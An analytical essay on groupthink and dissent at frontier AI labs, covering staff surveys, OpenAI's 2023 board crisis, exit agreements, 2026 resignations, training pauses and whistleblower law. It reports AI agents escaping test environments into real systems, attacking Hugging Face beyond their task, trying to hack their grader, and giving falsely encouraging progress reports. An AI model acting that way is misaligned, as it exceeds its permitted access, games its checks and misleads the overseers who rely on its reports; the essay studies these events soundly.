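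Epoch's researchers caught the problem by checking the work. Staff at a lab can do that too, and they have more reason than most people to know how models exaggerate. But checking takes skilled people's time, and a team that has just received good news from its agents may be less inclined to check. Owen and Bye's test shows that agents' reports can be falsely encouraging, but they do not claim that these reports have misled anyone at a lab.

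### How much of the error comes from the group

Most of the mistakes described here can be explained without groupthink. The developers in the first trial made their forecasts task by task, and economists with no stake in the matter erred in the same direction. They may all have been influenced by the general excitement about AI, but that is different from colleagues persuading one another.

Anthropic's procedures could have added to these individual errors. People who vote in a Slack poll by adding an emoji can usually see how their colleagues have voted. The follow-up conversations changed the results of a staff survey in only one direction. The company's public statement in August was also firmer than its private estimate, but that was a choice about what to publish and isn't evidence of what anyone believed.

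To measure how groups affect productivity estimates, a lab could randomly assign some employees to answer on a private form and others to vote where colleagues can see. It would also need to time a sample of their work with and without AI. If AI actually made employees 2 times as productive, but private answers averaged 2.5 times and visible votes averaged 4, individual misjudgment would account for 0.5 of the error in the visible votes and the visible voting for the other 1.5.

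### Do staff expect their own lab to lead?

None of the surveys described so far reports how likely employees think their own lab is to lead. The evidence about this belief comes from former employees, interviews and public boasts. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work don't show whether they expect their lab to lead, because rivals also use AI and may have sped up just as much.

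A survey could fill the gap if an outside organization ran it at several labs at once and kept individual answers from the employers. It would need a precise question, such as which company's model will have the highest score on Epoch's index on a certain date. Employees would divide 100 percent among the named companies, which avoids the coarse answers in Anthropic's survey. The results might look like these invented ones:

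| Average answer from staff at | Lab A will lead | Lab B will lead | Lab C will lead | Another company will lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Lab B | 30% | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Lab C | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |

The chances that staffs give their own labs add up to 140 percent, so together they overrate their labs by at least 40 percentage points. Each staff also rates its own lab's chances 25 points higher than rival staffs do.

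Asking lab staff to forecast many contests would help to show who is wrong. If a lab's staff correctly gave it a 60 percent chance of winning each of 20 contests, the chance of it winning six or fewer would be less than 1 in 100. This calculation requires the contests to be fairly independent, which is hard to arrange when one strong model can win many of them at once.

Rivals' unreleased models still make it hard to check whether a lab's staff are right about who is ahead. METR's work at Anthropic suggests a way to do this. METR recorded when each internal model became available to most employees and how well it scored. An evaluator with the same access at several labs could later determine which lab had been ahead on a given day and compare that with what each lab's staff had believed at the time.

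To isolate the group's effect on confidence, researchers could ask each lab to announce a strategy meeting in advance, then survey a random half of its staff before the meeting and the other half after. If confidence rose but accuracy didn't, that would be evidence that the meeting had inflated confidence. The survey should also include people who had turned down jobs at the lab, to measure the selection effect.

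Trustworthiness has no index of this kind, though outsiders can measure a few things related to it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

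## Does dissent inside AI labs change decisions?

Nobody can yet measure from outside how trustworthy a lab is, so the public depends partly on employees to object when something is wrong. For an objection to change a decision, someone must have a doubt, voice it and get it to a person with the power to change the decision, and that person must act on it. Janis wrote mostly about doubts that people never voice, but a lab can also hear many doubts and still not change its decisions.

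### The firing and return of Sam Altman

In the industry's best-known act of dissent, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who voted to remove him. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a long memo about Altman's conduct and sent it only to the independent directors, because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussion.

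The directors had the legal power to act on their doubts and fire Altman, but they could not keep him out. They said little in public about their reasons. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job and said it would hire anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

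More than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, but they had reasons to do so other than groupthink. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the sale at risk. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that staff had believed the company would collapse without Altman, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

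The signers could also see who else had signed. Suppose 300 of the 770 employees wanted Altman back badly enough to sign even if no one else did, another 250 would sign once a third of their colleagues had, and 180 more would sign once two thirds had. The letter would have 730 names, although there might be only 300 firm supporters in a secret ballot.

The crisis is weaker evidence about dissent over safety than people often assume. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and by OpenAI's account the firm found that the board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The crisis did show that employees had enough power to reverse a board decision by threatening to leave, and in 2023 they used that power to support their chief executive.

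### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Few former employees had been so blunt, and within days the journalist Kelsey Piper explained why in Vox. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

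These agreements could create an illusion of unanimity even without any group dynamics. Current staff heard little criticism from former colleagues and could easily have concluded that those colleagues had little to criticize.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take the shares. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. This is the clearest case of dissent changing a decision at a frontier lab, because no accident or new law explains the timing and OpenAI did much of what the critics wanted. But the critics needed a journalist to get this result, and the change did not slow OpenAI's research.

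On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

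OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It later published its policy on raising concerns. It did not give employees the right to disclose confidential information publicly if internal channels failed, a right that would have weakened the company's control much more than a hotline does.

### The resignations of 2026

Employees who left in 2026 spoke more freely. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he wrote that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most."

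Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. He also doubts that anyone will find the political will to slow AI down while only the companies can see what their best models do.

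Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and within days the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves."

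He gave up his Anthropic shares by quitting after four months, two months before any would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company too, so this gives little reason to doubt his sincerity.

His evidence is more limited than the post suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do under pressure. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh made much the same complaint two months later, though neither man can show how common the attitude is.

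A resignation gets attention, but it also removes a dissenter, so a lab's staff as a whole can become more confident without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 doubt its strategy. In one year, 30 percent of the doubters leave, but only 5 percent of everyone else. If a tenth of the 125 replacements are doubters, the lab ends the year with about 222 doubters, down from 300.

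### Staff campaigns

Employees who stayed tried to change their companies from within. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers openly criticized the group. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

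These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. In 2025, companies offered the best of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives now have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. An employee the company could replace in a month has much less power, even if she is the one who notices the problem.

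Some people have reasons to exaggerate the researchers' influence. Employees like to think their campaigns worked. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, a convenient explanation for someone annoyed by the company's changes of position. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, but its policy positions depend on how fast its technology is advancing. People close to the companies also say executives were adapting to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after safety incidents. Companies also had good reason to help write regulation once some of it looked inevitable.

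The Brockman donation is the best evidence that the campaigns mattered, because staff had criticized that particular group and no safety incident bears directly on it. The change on regulation has too many plausible causes to be credited mainly to staff.

On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. A lab that could lose a dangerous model to thieves has to punish leaks. But employees who can't tell whether a colleague was fired for a leak or an opinion will probably become more careful about both.

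For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke in November to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

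The article gives no figure for "many," and two dozen people would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's staff alone. Still, these employees know that others agree with them, while most of Janis's examples involved a handful of advisers who each thought no one else had doubts.

### What stopped the training runs

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work in 2026. Comparing the dates of those decisions with the dates of the protests can help show why.

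In the summer, both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. PBS reports that both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Dario Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

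| Decision in 2026 | Reason the company gave | Dissent that came before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 7: OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities | The July letter from lab employees |
| August 18: OpenAI pauses parts of its frontier training | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | The July letter |
| September 20: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access | The July letter, and the departures of Benton and Coxon |
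| November 30: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A higher standard of safety, with no particular incident | All of these, and the fears that Mills reported |

Coxon and Benton went public in September, too late for that to have caused the August decisions. OpenAI's reason for slowing Astra was a rule it had written years earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's preparedness framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, required the slowdown until better safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the wider pause that month to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) connects that pause with an unreleased model's escape.

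The September pause came soon after another incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's new containment measures. While the pause was still on, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

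Even so, dissent probably affected how OpenAI's leaders responded. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote on September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Later that week, reports emerged that Altman had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to a combination of resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security incidents.

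A pause may require both an incident and people who insist on a response. A lab could explain away an escape if its staff stayed quiet, or tell angry staff that the danger was hypothetical if there had been no incident. If both were necessary at OpenAI, it makes no sense to ask which deserves more credit. A researcher could learn more from labs that had a similar incident but little internal protest. Amodei says less severe incidents happened across the industry, so there should be cases to compare.

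Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for a decision that dissent caused, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It also reports that the company might extend the delay in January.

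But outsiders had also been pressing the company. On November 19, the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Ortutay (2026) also notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pressure on the whole industry had grown after models appeared to evade human instructions.

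Mills's article probably didn't cause the delay. Although it came out six days before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic's spokesperson had already told her that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The employees' fears described in the article may well have influenced that decision, since they predated it.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the delay was announced. Investors may have liked the caution, or taken it as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Either way, the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety hurt it financially.

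Some of the outside pressure was against pausing. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters."

### Two readings of loud dissent

A skeptic of the groupthink explanation can point to this public dissent. Janis's model predicts that people will censor themselves, but Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly backed Coxon the day he resigned, and several of their colleagues also endorsed Coxon's concerns. OpenAI's chief scientist questioned how long the company could responsibly continue at full speed. More than 1,000 lab employees had supported a petition called "pacing the frontier," and Amodei gave his September essay almost the same name.

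The other reading is that staff doubt nearly everything about AI except that their own lab should be at the front. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about the danger, and that Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe. But he also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, so he did not accept Coxon's charge that the company was acting irresponsibly. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop.

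Amodei (2026) makes the most explicit case for leading in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that his "race to the top" works better if the company setting the example is ahead. He says he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that Anthropic has made mistakes in balancing the two effects.

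Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Employees could hold the company to this more easily if its leaders said in advance which results would change their minds.

Most proposals to slow down do not help decide between the two readings, because they would slow everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead. Altman suggested a joint pause, and Pachocki proposed limits that would apply to the whole industry. Someone certain that their lab must lead can support all of these, since they would leave the ranking unchanged. Some insiders favor keeping the strongest models inside the company, which would not require a lab to give up its lead either.

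A lab's willingness to slow down alone is a better test. If a lab thinks it is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival, it can delay for six weeks and still be first, so that delay is weak evidence of how much its leaders need to be first. A twelve-week delay would mean accepting second place. CA23 guessed that Anthropic's lead in building AI was less than a month, in which case the company could lose its lead by delaying for six weeks unless its rivals also slow down. Willingness to take that risk is evidence against the idea that nobody at Anthropic will question the need to be first. But Anthropic's leaders may think their lead is longer, and OpenAI had recently adopted safety requirements that could slow its own releases.

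The insiders who told Mills that companies should stop training altogether reject the premise of the race. Their anonymity is only weak evidence that this is the one doubt that is hard to voice at work, because employees who discuss confidential models with a reporter normally stay anonymous, whatever their opinion.

The law may also stop people from acting on their doubts. Benton points out that companies that agree to hold back together could face antitrust lawsuits, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support. A lab's leaders could therefore be unable to agree on a slowdown with their rivals, even if they wanted one and trusted the rivals to comply.

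On balance, this record is hard to reconcile with groupthink as Janis described it. It fits quite well with a narrower version in which staff argue about the danger but take the lab's own role for granted. It remains unknown whether people at either company are too confident in that role.

### Having to answer for a decision

One way researchers have tried to make groups take doubts seriously is to tell members that they will have to justify their decision. In 1991 Marceline Kroon, Paul 't Hart and Dik van Kreveld put groups into a situation designed to encourage groupthink. Some groups did not have to account for their decision, some had to account for it collectively, and in others each member had to account for it individually. The accountable groups reached their decisions differently and were less prone to groupthink. Individual accountability seemed to work better than collective accountability,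 perhaps because a member of a group can expect somebody else to do the explaining.

Kroon, van Kreveld and Jacob Rabbie followed this with a 1992 experiment that compared groups with people deciding alone, and men with women. This time, the effects of accountability depended partly on who was deciding. The experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they show that accountability can help but not how much it would help a company's leadership.

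The audience matters as well. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that it makes people more self-critical only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. They should not know what their audience thinks, because people who know what an audience wants to hear tend to say it. The audience should be well informed and care more about how people made the decision than about what they decided.

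An Anthropic manager who has to justify a training run to Amodei knows a lot about what he thinks. She would probably reason more carefully if she had to justify it to a panel whose opinions she could not predict. But if the lab consults the panel only after the run has started, she will mostly look for reasons to defend starting it.

### Sincere and appointed dissenters

Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group's preferred option. The role has appeal for a lab because someone assigned to disagree doesn't risk offending anyone. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether an assigned devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees.

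In one study, sincere dissent from a minority led people to come up with more and better solutions than having someone play devil's advocate did. This was true of all three versions of the devil's advocate tested, including one in which the advocate was known to believe the position they argued. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the view they already held.

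One likely reason is that a sincere dissenter makes colleagues wonder whether they are wrong. They can treat an appointed dissenter's objections as a formality and feel that they have considered both sides. A devil's advocate can still help bring out facts that only one member knows, as the hidden-profile experiments found, because those facts are true whether or not the person stating them sincerely disagrees.

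A lab that relies on red teams to attack its plans and models will therefore get good information about flaws, but it shouldn't expect them to weaken its belief that it ought to lead. It would need people in its discussions who sincerely doubt that belief, and a company that screens applicants for commitment to its mission may have very few. Benton and Coxon, who have left, were among the people most likely to have been useful in this way.

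### Whistleblower law

A law can protect dissent even when a lab's leaders don't want to hear it. This matters because a group may sincerely promise to protect dissenters, then regret the promise when it hears bad news.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses the right-to-warn letter's complaint that older laws covered only illegal acts. Frontier developers may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if those employees report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone at the company with authority to address the problem.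 Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response.

The protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing these risks, so a researcher who makes models more capable may not qualify. It also doesn't cover someone who goes to a journalist or posts on X.

The European Union's rules go further in some ways. Its whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report straight to the authorities, and in limited circumstances to the public, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove it had another reason. People cannot sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's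 could not stop a protected report. However, the directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers in general, and it gives little help to an employee in San Francisco.

Such laws matter most when few people know about a problem. If 200 employees know and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 98 percent. If only ten know, the chance is 18 percent. If legal protection raised each of those ten people's chance of reporting to 10 percent, the figure would rise to 65 percent.

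Neither law protects an employee who thinks her lab should not be leading the AI race, because that is an opinion about strategy rather than a report of a danger or an offense. She may have no new facts to disclose, and her employer can deny her a promotion without breaking either law.

### Outside evaluators with a desk at the lab

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. They had begun work by November. Amodei wants the law to require the same of other frontier companies, and he compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

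A dissenter's objection usually fails when she has to persuade her manager or give up her job. Embedded evaluators could give her another option, because they come from outside the company but work inside it and could examine her evidence. They also have no shares or promotions at stake. They could compare what staff say in private with what the company publishes, which is hard to do during a week-long visit.

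Outside evaluators still depend on the company they evaluate. A lab that invites them voluntarily can limit what they see or publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. An organization that needs access for its work may be lenient with the company that grants it. Evaluators may also come from the same small community as the company's staff. Benton, for example, will know where to look if METR sends him back to Anthropic, but he spent years sharing its assumptions.

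After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks they were watching, and a culture inside the Fed in which employees were afraid to speak up and tried to reach consensus. These problems arose even with supervisors who worked inside the banks and had legal authority over them. AI evaluators also work inside the labs they check, but at most labs they do not yet have legal authority, and they will need colleagues outside the lab who can tell when they have started to think like the people they are checking.
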